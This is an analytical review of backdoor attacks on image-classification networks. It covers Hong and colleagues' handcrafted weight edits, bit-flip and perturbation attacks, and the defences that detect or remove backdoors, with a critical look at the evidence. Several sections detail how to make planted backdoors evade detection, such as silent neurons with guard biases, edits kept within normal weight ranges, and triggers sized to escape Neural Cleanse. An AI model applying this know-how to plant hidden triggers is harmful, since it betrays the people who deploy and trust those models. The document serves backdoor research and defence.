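Separation ranges from 0, where the two curves are practically identical, to 1, where they do not overlap. The attack starts with the neurons that have the highest separation in each layer and changes weights until the separation exceeds 0.99.

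If both curves have the same spread, a gap of one standard deviation between their averages gives a separation of only 0.38. Such a neuron would be useless as a switch, because many clean images would activate it more strongly than many triggered ones. A separation of 0.99 requires a gap of about 5.2 standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the averages would then put 0.5 per cent of each group on the wrong side, or 50 of 10,000 clean images. These figures are approximate, because the activations of ReLU neurons cannot fall below zero and so fit a normal curve only roughly.

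A neuron separates clean images from those with the trigger better when the inputs that respond to the trigger count for more than the others. Multiplying all of its incoming weights by ten does not help, because this widens the spread of activations as much as the gap between the two groups. Hong and colleagues therefore strengthen the connections from neurons already chosen in the previous layer. Where clean images gave the higher activation, they reverse the sign of the weight, much as a NOT gate inverts its input. If that is not enough, they weaken the connections from the remaining neurons.

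Combining several weak signals also helps. If 27 neurons each have a gap of one standard deviation and vary independently, the gap in their sum is 27 times a single neuron's, but the spread is only √27, or about 5.2, times as large. The sum therefore has a gap of 5.2 standard deviations, enough for a separation of 0.99. Real neurons do not vary independently, so an attacker would need more of them or would need to repeat the process over several layers.

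Hong and colleagues then set the biases so that clean images leave the chosen neurons at or near zero, which also helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Finally, they strengthen the connections from these neurons to the target logit, as with the weight of 20 in the two-pixel example.

### Filters and triggers that suit each other

Separation is easier to produce in convolutional layers. A filter responds most strongly to the pattern in its own weights, so the attacker can replace a spare filter with a copy of the trigger. For example, if the trigger is a 4 × 4 checkerboard of eight white and eight black pixels, the filter can have a weight of 1 at each white position and −1 at each black one. The checkerboard then gives a total of 8, while an all-white or all-black patch gives 0.

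If the trigger is a plain white square, all 16 weights are 1, and any white wall or patch of sky in a photograph gives the same total as the trigger. Hong and colleagues found that a checkerboard made it much easier to separate clean and triggered activations than a square of one colour did. After the first layer, they repeat the process, using the average difference between clean and triggered activations in place of the trigger.

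Carrying the signal by hand through the many convolutional layers of a deep network is laborious, so Hong and colleagues leave those layers unchanged and adjust the trigger instead. An optimisation program changes the colours inside the patch until the existing layers respond to it as strongly as possible, and the attacker then edits only the fully connected layers at the end. Hong and colleagues call this a meet-in-the-middle attack, after a cryptographic technique that works from both ends of a problem.

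The adjusted trigger is partly an adversarial example, since it exploits responses the network had before it was modified. It also restricts the attacker, who has to compute it for the particular network and will find the resulting pattern of coloured pixels harder to pass off as an everyday sticker.

### Earlier changes to finished weights

Some earlier attackers inserted backdoors by searching for suitable changes to a finished network, so Hong and colleagues' claim that earlier attackers used only poisoning is too strong. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, attacked a system that checks whether a person's face matches their claimed identity, to make it accept one particular impostor as one particular user. The impostor's face was the trigger, so nobody had to alter the photograph.

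Their program randomly picked some of the weights in one layer, added random numbers to them and tested the result. After many such attempts, it kept the version that accepted the impostor most often without losing much accuracy elsewhere, then repeated the process from that version. This required test images but no training data or knowledge of what any neuron did.

The method was slow and often failed. On a 50-layer face network, a couple of hundred attempts took 12 to 18 hours, even with graphics processors. Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of impostor and user, with 300 to 400 attempts for each pair. They counted an attack as successful if the network accepted the impostor at least 40 per cent of the time and its accuracy on other inputs stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. Only 15 per cent of the pairs succeeded, though a few reached acceptance rates of up to 75 per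 cent.

In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), Garg, Kumar, Goel and colleagues replaced random search with further training. They trained a finished network on clean and triggered images but kept every weight within a small distance, ε, of its original value. Such small changes can add up across a neuron's inputs. If 1,000 inputs each have an activation of 1 and each of their weights rises by 0.005, the neuron's total weighted input rises by 5.

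They tested networks of 20, 32 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With ε at 0.005, the trigger worked 90.6, 99.4 and 99.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Clean accuracy fell from 91.5 to 87.3 per cent in the shallowest network and from 93.3 to 92.0 per cent in the deepest. At 0.002, the success rates were 18, 37 and 75 per cent, so deeper networks were easier to backdoor with very small changes. The method also worked on text classifiers, but the researchers had full access to the training data, which someone who downloads a public model usually lacks.

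Garg and colleagues thought such small changes might pass for the rounding errors that come from storing a model in a less precise format. Hong and colleagues argue that the small size is a weakness, because a defender can remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the network or adding random noise to its weights. Garg and colleagues left defences to future work and did not test either method.

The opposite approach changes very few weights by a lot. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) considered an attacker who alters a network while it is running by flipping bits in the computer's memory. Earlier research had shown that a program can sometimes flip bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, a technique called row hammer. Flipping the top bit of an eight-bit weight, which ranges from −128 to 127, changes its value by 128, so a weight of 5 becomes −123.

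Rakin and colleagues first find the neurons in the last layer that most affect the target class and compute a trigger that excites them. They then use a batch of test images to work out new values for the weights on those neurons, and list the bits that differ. On one CIFAR-10 network with 88 million bits of weights, flipping 84 bits in 24 weights made the trigger work 92 per cent of the time but reduced clean accuracy from about 92 to 82 per cent. Flipping 413 bits in 97 weights reduced clean accuracy only to 89 per cent, and the trigger worked 93 per cent of the time, but an attacker using row hammer would have about five times as many bits to flip.

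The results varied considerably between tasks. On photographed house numbers, Rakin and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy from 99.6 to 73.9 per cent and succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time. For a poisoned network, accuracy and attack success were about 99 and 100 per cent. One advantage of Rakin and colleagues' attack is that it flips the bits after the owner has deployed the network, so any inspection before deployment examines a clean file.

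Hong and colleagues object that large changes to a few weights stand out from the rest of a layer, where the values normally form a bell curve. A defender could spot the outliers or clip them to a smaller size. Hong and colleagues try to avoid both problems in their own attack by making changes as large as possible, so that they resist noise, without exceeding the largest weight already in the layer. Someone editing by hand can set weights to any value, whereas training moves them only along paths that reduce its loss.

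*Subnet Replacement* (2021) presents a similar attack, but assumes an attacker who knows a network's design and none of its weights, whereas Hong and colleagues' attacker has to know them all. A follow-up, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), describes the method. The attacker prepares a very narrow network that responds to the trigger, then overwrites an equally narrow part of the victim's network with it. This works whatever the old weights were, because most networks have more neurons than they need and lose little accuracy when a few are replaced.

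### How well the handcrafted attack worked

Hong and colleagues tested their attack on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, and photographs of 65 public figures (PubFigs). They used a fully connected network, a standard convolutional network and two deeper networks, ResNet18 and Inception-ResNet. The triggers were three 4 × 4 patches in the lower right corner (a plain square, a checkerboard and a random pattern) and a watermark across the image.

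The table compares their handcrafted backdoors with ones they made by poisoning. Each of the last two columns gives clean accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent.

| Network and images | Trigger | Accuracy before the attack | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Square | 97 | 97, 100 | 95, 100 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Checkerboard | 97 | 97, 100 | 94, 100 |
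| Fully connected, SVHN | Square | 81 | 74, 93 | 81, 96 |
| Fully connected, SVHN | Checkerboard | 81 | 83, 100 | 81, 100 |
| Fully connected, SVHN | Random | 81 | 83, 99 | 80, 100 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | Checkerboard | 89 | 89, 96 | 88, 100 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | Random | 89 | 89, 98 | 86, 99 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Square | 92 | 91, 99 | 91, 99 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 92 | 91, 98 | 91, 97 |
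| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Random | 92 | 91, 99 | 91, 96 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 92 | 91, 100 | 91, 100 |
| Inception-ResNet, PubFigs | Watermark | 98 | 98, 97 | 99, 99 |

Every handcrafted backdoor in the table worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy never fell by more than about 3 percentage points. Success rates were about as high as with poisoning. Handcrafting reduced accuracy slightly more than poisoning did, with the handcrafted network less accurate in six of the twelve rows and more accurate in two. For handwritten digits, a fall in accuracy from 97 to 94 per cent doubles the number of errors.

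The published paper reports results for 13 of 24 combinations, including ResNet18 with the watermark. Hong and colleagues left a cell empty if the trigger did not suit the network or if poisoning and handcrafting both failed, and the table does not show which reason applied. For the faces, they explain that the network barely responds to the corners of an image, where the patches would go. By their rule, a cell would not be left empty if a suitable trigger worked with poisoning but not with handcrafting. Still, the figure of 96 per cent covers only combinations in which a backdoor could be planted, and an attacker who wants to use a particular trigger might fail.

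The CIFAR-10 and face results also depended on adjusting the trigger to the network. They show that an attacker can backdoor those networks with some patch of a given size and position, but they don't show that every such patch would work.

All the backdoors had the same target class. Hong and colleagues say that the attacker can switch to another class by raising a different logit, which is plausible because only the last connections would change. However, Rakin and colleagues tried all ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets and found that the success rate ranged from 81 to 99 per cent. They raised the lower rates by moving the trigger to a different part of the image.

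The handcrafted attack used 50 to 100 images, while the poisoned networks had triggers on 5 to 20 per cent of their training images, or 2,500 to 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Poisoning can work with fewer images. When Hong and colleagues varied the number on CIFAR-10, handcrafting succeeded every time with 50 images and poisoning did about as well with 1,000. Tran and colleagues had earlier planted working backdoors by poisoning 500.

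Poisoning also requires a training run, whereas Hong and colleagues edited the smaller networks in a few minutes on a laptop and Inception-ResNet in about an hour. But their sample images came from the same collections as the test images. An attacker who had to gather substitutes from the internet would measure the activations less accurately, and might need more images or reduce the network's accuracy more.

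## Which defences did handcrafted backdoors evade, and why?

Handcrafted backdoors evade defences that search the training data, because the attack doesn't change that data. The results against defences that examine or repair the finished network are weaker. The backdoors escaped Neural Cleanse when the attacker used a large trigger or accepted a lower success rate, but an attacker who poisons the training data can also do both. Handcrafted backdoors survived short fine-tuning slightly better than poisoned ones did, and survived fine-pruning better on one set of images and worse on another.

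### Filters on the training data

Handcrafted backdoors evade spectral signatures and activation clustering because these defences detect backdoors by finding poisoned images in the training data, and a handcrafted attack adds none. This follows from how the attack and the defences work, so it needs no experiment and holds for a network of any size.

The advantage of editing weights over poisoning data is smaller than it seems, though. A dishonest contractor who trains a network on a customer's data could poison a private copy and return only the network, leaving the customer's copy clean. Editing the weights helps the contractor only if the customer also demands the data and code used in training, because the contractor can then hand over clean data and code.

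### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse can find a trigger only if it is small and almost always works. Hong and colleagues dropped each condition in turn on networks that read handwritten digits. With triggers larger than 12 × 12 pixels, Neural Cleanse detected at most 10 per cent of the backdoored networks. With an 8 × 8 trigger it detected none, once the attacker had lowered the attack success rate to 93 per cent. (An appendix puts the necessary sacrifice higher, at 10 to 30 per cent.)

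Wang and colleagues had already found a size limit for Neural Cleanse of 18 per cent of the image for poisoned backdoors on digits. A 12 × 12 square covers 18.4 per cent of a digit image, so the handcrafted backdoors evaded detection at practically the same size as poisoned ones. Rah and Cho, in a paper accepted in 2024, again describe Neural Cleanse as missing triggers above a certain size.

Lowering the backdoor's success rate helps it evade detection because the search accepts only patterns that work on more than 99 per cent of images. If the real trigger works on only 93 per cent, the search has to enlarge the pattern until it works on most of the remaining images too. The target class then looks more like the others. An attacker who poisons the training data can also weaken a backdoor, for instance by poisoning fewer images.

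Hong and colleagues report no results for poisoned networks in this test, so it doesn't show how much the editing contributed. They had to enlarge or weaken the trigger, which suggests that editing alone was not enough. Their preference for checkerboards and random patterns probably didn't help either. Wang and colleagues had tried squares of randomly coloured pixels on four poisoned networks, and checkerboards on traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse caught them all.

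The test also can't flag a backdoor in a network with only two classes, a limitation any attacker can exploit. Suppose the two classes need patterns of sizes 10 and 50. The median is 30 and both sizes are 20 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is 20 and each class gets an anomaly index of 20 / (1.4826 × 20), or about 0.67. With two classes the distances from the median are always equal, so the index stays at about 0.67 whatever the sizes are, below the cut-off of 2.

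### Fine-tuning and neurons that stay silent

Fine-tuning on clean images leaves silent neurons as they are, and a short calculation shows why. Take one neuron on the path from the trigger to the target class. It receives inputs x_j, forms the total z = Σ w_j x_j + b, and outputs a = ReLU(z). Training moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss L changes as that weight changes. By the chain rule,

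∂L/∂w_j = ∂L/∂a × ReLU′(z) × x_j

The middle factor, the slope of ReLU, is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If the total is negative for some image, the whole product is zero, however large the other factors are. The same goes for the bias, whose gradient has 1 in place of x_j. A weight v that carries the neuron's output onward to a later neuron with total z′ has the gradient

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂z′ × a

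which is also zero, because a is zero. So if the neuron is silent on every image used for fine-tuning, the gradients change none of the weights leading into it or out of it, after one pass through the data or after a thousand.

The neuron that computed ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), and was connected to the target logit with a weight of 20, behaves this way. On a clean image with one white pixel, its total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Its two weights, its bias and the weight of 20 all have a gradient of zero. When both pixels turn white, it still adds 10 to the target logit. (Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, a setting called weight decay, and that does wear down silent neurons.)

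Liu and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness in poisoned networks. Editing gives the attacker more control, because they can lower a neuron's bias until clean images rarely activate it. Hong and colleagues call this the guard bias.

The guard is incomplete because some clean images still activate the neuron. It makes a neuron respond only when its total is roughly one to three standard deviations above its average on clean images. If those totals follow a normal curve, 15.9 per cent of clean images still activate the neuron at one standard deviation, 2.3 per cent at two and 0.13 per cent at three. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, about 7,900, 1,100 or 70 would therefore still produce a gradient.

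Fine-tuning can also disable the backdoor by changing the earlier neurons that feed the backdoor neuron, since some of them respond to ordinary images. If fine-tuning weakened the two incoming signals in the example from 1 to 0.7, the total for a triggered image would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the backdoor would stop working even though the backdoor neuron's own weights had not changed.

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for five epochs (full passes through the training data). The success rate of the handcrafted backdoors fell by at most about 11 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for poisoned ones. The poisoned backdoor survived better in one case, the watermark on CIFAR-10. These differences are small, and fine-tuning of this length does little to remove either kind of backdoor.

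Hong and colleagues concede that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it goes on long enough. Taken strictly, the zero-gradient argument implies that it never would, because a completely inactive neuron would never change. Both claims can hold if the neurons are not completely inactive or the earlier layers drift. The practical question is therefore how long the defender must continue fine-tuning.

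Five epochs of fine-tuning do not settle that. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned until convergence, which took a few minutes on high-end graphics processors. Hong and colleagues argue that a customer with enough computing power to run every known defence would not have outsourced the training. That is a reasonable objection to running every defence, but it hardly applies to a few more minutes of fine-tuning.

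### Fine-pruning

To prepare for fine-pruning, Hong and colleagues wrote a trigger-shaped filter into a convolutional layer and then pruned the network themselves, as a defender would. If pruning removed the new filter before accuracy had dropped by about 3 per cent (5 per cent in the more detailed description), they overwrote a different filter instead. A defender therefore could not prune the filters they kept without a similar loss of accuracy.

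After fine-pruning, the handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 81 per cent of the time. Their success rates were 9 to 27 percentage points higher than those of backdoors created by data poisoning on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10.

Those figures imply that the poisoned backdoors on CIFAR-10 still worked at least 86 per cent of the time. Fine-pruning failed on those networks whether the attacker had poisoned the data or edited the weights, though attackers who edited the weights did worse.

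Differences between the two attacks may explain the split. On SVHN, the attacker replaced filters in the convolutional network and chose ones that resisted pruning. On CIFAR-10, the attacker left the convolutional layers unchanged and adjusted the trigger to suit them. Pruning acts on the convolutional layers, where the CIFAR-10 attacker had not selected filters for resistance. This explanation is a conjecture, and it would not account for results on the fully connected networks, which have no filters.

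Poisoners can also prepare for pruning, as Liu and colleagues did in their adaptive attack. On spoken digits, a defender had to give up 55 per cent of clean accuracy to prune that backdoor as thoroughly as an ordinary one, which required giving up only 4. Fine-tuning after the pruning defeated the adaptive attack, so the handcrafted backdoors did better than this poisoned one. But Hong and colleagues compared their attack, which was prepared for pruning, with ordinary poisoning, which was not. This gave their method an advantage unrelated to how the backdoor got into the weights.

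### Noise, clipping and the distribution of weights

A defender can also disturb the weights without training. Hong and colleagues added random noise to their handcrafted networks and increased it until clean accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. They repeated this five times for each of 15 combinations of network, images and trigger. At that point every backdoor still worked at least 98 per cent of the time on average.

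The researchers expected this result because they had made their changes large. But noise might not remove small changes either. In the earlier example, raising 1,000 weights by 0.005 each adds 5 to a neuron's total, because the changes all push the same way. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight shifts the total by only about 0.16, because it mostly cancels out and its effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. To shift the total by 5, the noise per weight would have to be about 32 times as large as the change to each weight. The appendix gives no noise results for small edits or for poisoned networks, so we can't conclude from the 98 per cent figure that handcrafted backdoors resist noise better than others.

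The test on handcrafted networks added noise without fine-tuning afterwards. Liu and colleagues had proposed doing both, which is a stronger defence. With enough noise, this amounts to retraining the network from random weights, so at some noise level the backdoor must disappear, but they did not determine how much noise that would take.

Clipping reduces every weight above a limit to that limit. The edited weights stay within the layer's existing range, so there are no outliers for clipping to remove. A limit low enough to affect them is likely to change unedited weights too. When clipping had reduced clean accuracy by 5 per cent, the backdoors worked between 86 and 100 per cent of the time, with rates below 95 per cent in six of the 15 combinations. The paper's main text gives a success rate of over 98 per cent against both noise and clipping, but the appendix supports that figure only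 for noise.

The same restraint hides the edits from a simple statistical check. Hong and colleagues plotted the weights of two layers in a fully connected SVHN network. They chose this network because the attack had changed a larger share of its weights than in any other network. The weights in the clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions all closely followed the usual bell curve, and the researchers found the versions hard to tell apart even with a clean network for comparison.

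This evidence comes from a few plots of one kind of network. The plots show how many weights have each value but not where those weights are, so they discard most of the information in the file. If an attacker swapped a weight of 0.1 with one of 0.4, the plot would stay the same, but the network would compute something different.

### Side effects of poisoning

Poisoning often teaches a network to respond to more than the intended trigger, and a defender may find an accidental trigger first. Hong and colleagues compared the two methods directly on this point. They took 16 test images, altered each one to fool the network, and cut 4 × 4 patches from the altered images. They pasted each patch onto the whole test set and measured how often it produced the target class. The figures are percentages, and a patch with no effect would score about 10.

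| Network and images | Intended trigger | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SVHN | Square | 97 | 19 |
| Fully connected, SVHN | Checkerboard | 84 | 18 |
| Fully connected, SVHN | Random | 70 | 19 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Square | 44 | 13 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 65 | 13 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Random | 91 | 13 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | Checkerboard | 47 | 23 |
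| Convolutional, SVHN | Random | 44 | 20 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 18 | 16 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Random | 14 | 15 |

The clearest measured difference between the two kinds of backdoor was whether the recovered patches worked as triggers. In the fully connected networks, they often worked for poisoned backdoors but rarely for handcrafted ones. The difference was smaller in the convolutional network for SVHN and absent in the one for CIFAR-10, where the method found no useful patches for either kind. Image classifiers in real use are rarely fully connected, so the difference may matter less for them.

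A related side effect of poisoning is that the network's mistakes tend to fall in the attacker's target class. Hong and colleagues prepared 20 clean networks for each of SVHN and CIFAR-10, then poisoned ten and handcrafted backdoors into the other ten. When they altered test images slightly to cause errors, the poisoned networks tended to misclassify the images as the target class, but the handcrafted ones did not.

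The handcrafted networks also made fewer errors on the altered images. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network with a checkerboard trigger, for example, the handcrafted versions classified 62 per cent correctly and the poisoned versions 15 per cent. The paper warns that this could give a customer false confidence. Such a large difference is surprising after changes to so few neurons, and the table has no figures for clean networks. The edits may have made it harder for the program to calculate how to alter an image, without making the network more robust.

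Another appendix reports the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. A high value means that small changes to the weights can alter the loss abruptly. On images with the trigger, the handcrafted networks had lower values than the poisoned ones in four of five comparisons. For digits with a square trigger, the handcrafted networks averaged 0.01 and the poisoned ones 0.77. The exception was SVHN with a square trigger, where the handcrafted average was slightly higher, at 17.9 against 15.3.

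This test provides only weak evidence. The values vary widely between samples, and in one case the handcrafted average is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 17.8. More importantly, the calculation uses images that carry the real trigger, which a defender does not have. Fine-tuning also raised the value for most of the handcrafted backdoors, by a factor of 26 for the digits with a square, but changed it little for most of the poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a short round of fine-tuning could make this kind of analysis more effective against their attack.

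TrojanNetDetector, a detector that needs no images, failed to flag the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with handcrafted backdoors. The paper doesn't report how it performed on poisoned versions of the same networks.

### How much did editing the weights contribute?

Poisoned backdoors were already defeating some of these defences. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) poisoned nine networks, using varied triggers and training settings, and ran several defences on each. Garg had helped devise both the original poisoning attack and fine-pruning. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the seven networks with a single backdoor.

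| Images | Trigger | No defence | After fine-pruning | After Neural Cleanse repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pattern that turns each digit into the next | 95.9 | 57.4 | Failed |
| Handwritten digits | Fixed noise | 100.0 | 14.7 | 4.8* |
| CIFAR-10 | Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8* |
| Traffic signs | Post-it note | 99.8 | 99.7 | 12.4 |
| Traffic signs | Photographic filter | 90.1 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
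| Faces | Sunglasses | 100.0 | 96.0 | 38.1* |
| Faces | Lipstick | 91.5 | 90.5 | 28.4* |

In the cases marked with an asterisk, the researchers told Neural Cleanse which class was the target, which a real defender would not know. Fine-pruning worked only once, even by the generous standard that any attack success rate below 20 per cent counts as a success for the defence.

The sunglasses trigger is the most telling case, because fine-pruning completely removed its backdoor in the original test on faces. Veldanda and Garg changed the training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the weights), and the backdoor survived. They found that clean images also activated the backdoor neurons in the new network, so pruning could no longer separate the backdoor from the network's normal behaviour. A poisoner could keep a success rate above 90 per cent under fine-pruning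 on four of these seven networks. Poisoning can therefore reach the handcrafted backdoors' success rate of 81 per cent or more, although the networks and images differ too much for an exact comparison.

Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning failed mostly because they rely on narrow assumptions. They appear to target the small, reliable triggers and standard training settings of the early poisoning experiments, which an attacker can depart from either by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights directly. The evidence supports this description better than Hong and colleagues' broader claim that existing defences implicitly target backdoors made by poisoning.

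An experiment that isolated the effect of editing would plant the same trigger in the same network by editing and by poisoning, match the success rates, and let both attackers prepare for the defence. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoners changed the training objective to evade detection, but their poisoned baseline uses ordinary data poisoning. A matched experiment might also show how much an attacker gains from the speed of editing, which nobody measured. An attacker can edit a small network, test it against a defence and edit it again within minutes, whereas a poisoner usually has to retrain after each attempt.

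The small size of the networks also limits the conclusions. The network for handwritten digits has 32 neurons in its first layer, and the attack uses one to three of them. A customer could train such a network from scratch on a laptop and would have no reason to outsource it. The convolutional network for SVHN has two convolutional layers of 32 filters each. Inception-ResNet, the only much deeper network in the noise and clipping tests, was tested there with a single trigger.

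Hong and colleagues report no results for some early defences, including the classifiers trained to recognise backdoored networks and ABS, the scanner that stimulates one neuron at a time. A backdoor spread over several neurons might well evade ABS. Veldanda and Garg evaded it by poisoning, with the backdoor that needs both a triangle and a square. But in the small digit network, a handcrafted backdoor may depend on just one or two neurons, which is close to what ABS was built to find.

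## How has the contest between planting and removal gone since?

Since Hong and colleagues' paper, defenders have developed removal methods that stop most known attacks, including one that edits weights directly. Attackers have responded with backdoors that survive those methods and others that activate when the user fine-tunes the network. Researchers have also found that a network can still respond to a slightly altered trigger after a defence appears to have removed the backdoor.

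### How researchers describe the contest

Hong and colleagues call the contest an arms race. They say defenders had an "important upper hand" because attackers were assumed to rely on poisoning, and they thought direct editing reversed that advantage. They expect neither side to win the "cat-and-mouse game" in the long run. They don't believe any defence can stop every possible backdoor, but they think that for any particular backdoored network there is a defence that would detect it. If they are right, the side that moves second has the advantage, provided it knows what the other side has done.

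Later writers mostly agree that neither side has won, and several think defenders have been overconfident. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) describes an ongoing battle in which removal methods often leave the backdoor in place. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) also warn of a "false sense of security", which they blame on easy tests. For language models, Li, Liu and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks made at another.

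The most encouraging results for defenders come from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Every attack failed against at least one defence that works on the weights. Attackers had concentrated on hiding the trigger in the image, or on making triggered images produce ordinary-looking activations, and had neglected the traces in the weights. The researchers then ended the defenders' lead by building an attack that avoids leaving those traces.

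### Three later removal methods

Three of the methods in that comparison date from between 2021 and 2023, and Hong and colleagues tested none of them.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that a small change can activate. It multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searches across the network for the values of δ and ξ, within a small limit, that cause the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to activate the backdoor without its trigger. ANP then gives every neuron a score between 0 and 1, adjusts the scores to keep the network accurate under the worst changes it can find, and removes the neurons with the lowest scores.

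The two-pixel backdoor neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), shows why this can work. It normally outputs 0 when only one pixel is white. If ANP raises the weighted sum by 40 per cent and shrinks the bias by 40 per cent, the output for one white pixel becomes 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, which adds 10 to the target logit with only half the trigger present. A bias that keeps a neuron at 0 on clean images therefore gives little protection against a defender who also changes the bias.

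I-BAU, an unlearning method, changes the images instead of the neurons. It searches for one small alteration v that, when added to every clean image, causes as many errors as possible, and then trains the network to give the correct labels anyway:

minimise over θ: the maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ r of the average of ℓ(f_θ(x + v), y)

θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss and r for the limit on the size of the alteration. The two searches alternate. I-BAU resembles the repair step of Neural Cleanse but doesn't need to identify the target class or find a small patch. A later variant, SAU, looks for altered images that fool both the original backdoored network and the partly repaired one, according to *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025).

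FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that uses sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when they all shift a little:

minimise over θ: the maximum over ‖u‖ ≤ r of L(θ + u)

At each step, FT-SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Its developers had noticed that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights overall, and the method shrinks those weights. Hong and colleagues kept each edited weight within its layer's normal range, but a neuron with many weights near the top of that range would still have unusually large weights overall.

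### Results, including one weight-edited backdoor

Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested these methods on a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10. Most defences used 1 per cent of the training images, and fine-pruning used 5 per cent. One of the 12 attacks, DFBA, edits weights directly, writing a path of single neurons, one per layer, into a trained network. It needs no images.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for some of the attacks. The last row is the researchers' own attack, Grond.

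| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 100.0 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 2.8 |
| Blended (a faint picture over the whole image) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Narcissus (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 24.0 |
| DFBA (edited weights) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 100.0 | 5.2 |
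| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 80.1 |

FT-SAM did best. After it was applied, none of the 12 older attacks succeeded more than 24 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy usually fell by one to three percentage points. It did less well on the larger photographs in a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where three of the eight older attacks still succeeded 76 to 99 per cent of the time.

The finding that every older attack failed somewhere also depends on a generous standard. Xu, Koffas and colleagues count an attack as failing once its success rate drops below 60 per cent, whereas Veldanda and Garg required less than 20 per cent. Narcissus's lowest rate against the nine removal methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison was 24 per cent, so it would have survived all nine by Veldanda and Garg's standard.

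In these studies, only the DFBA results show how ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM perform on a weight-edited backdoor. ANP and FT-SAM nearly disabled the backdoor, and fine-pruning disabled it completely, reducing its success rate to 0.03 per cent. ANP and two other pruning methods left the network with the same clean accuracy, 88.96 per cent, so they may have cut the same path. I-BAU had no effect, and neither did another method that reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it.

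The likely reason is that both failed methods search for a trigger by following gradients from clean images. A silent neuron provides no gradient towards its trigger, but its silence makes it an obvious candidate for pruning. This doesn't explain why ordinary fine-tuning, which should have left a silent path alone, reduced DFBA's success rate to 10.1 per cent. It may have done so by changing the earlier layers or through weight decay.

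The DFBA test covers one network and one set of images, and it leaves out Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoor. They chose filters that pruning would spare, so their backdoor might resist pruning better than DFBA but resist a search for triggers less well, though nobody in these studies tested this.

The Grond attack shows how quickly a good result for defenders can become outdated. The attacker trains the network on poisoned images. After each pass through the data, the attacker finds the neurons that could react most strongly to a change in their input and resets their weights to the layer's average, in effect running a defence during the attack. This spreads the backdoor over many neurons, so none stands out. Against five defences based on fine-tuning, Grond's average success rate was 29 percentage points higher than that of Narcissus, the best older attack.

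Part of that success may not come from the backdoor. Grond's trigger is a barely visible pattern computed to fool a clean network, so it might work to some extent on a network without a backdoor. Grond also needs control of the training run, which someone who downloads and edits a public model doesn't have.

### Data-free edits and their guarantees

DFBA needs no data, while Hong and colleagues' method needs at least a few dozen images. The path DFBA creates through the network relies on convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small part of the picture. *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended data-free editing to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly mix information among all of them. This mixing would dilute a signal from one patch, so the attack stores the signal in one reserved number and edits the intermediate layers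 to leave that number almost unchanged. The last layer then uses it to raise the target logit.

Shen and colleagues report success rates near 100 per cent, with little loss of accuracy and an edit that takes milliseconds. They also offer theoretical guarantees that the triggers produce a strong and stable response and that the stored number survives its passage through the layers. These guarantees hold for the weights as the attacker leaves them, but a defender who fine-tunes the network changes those weights.

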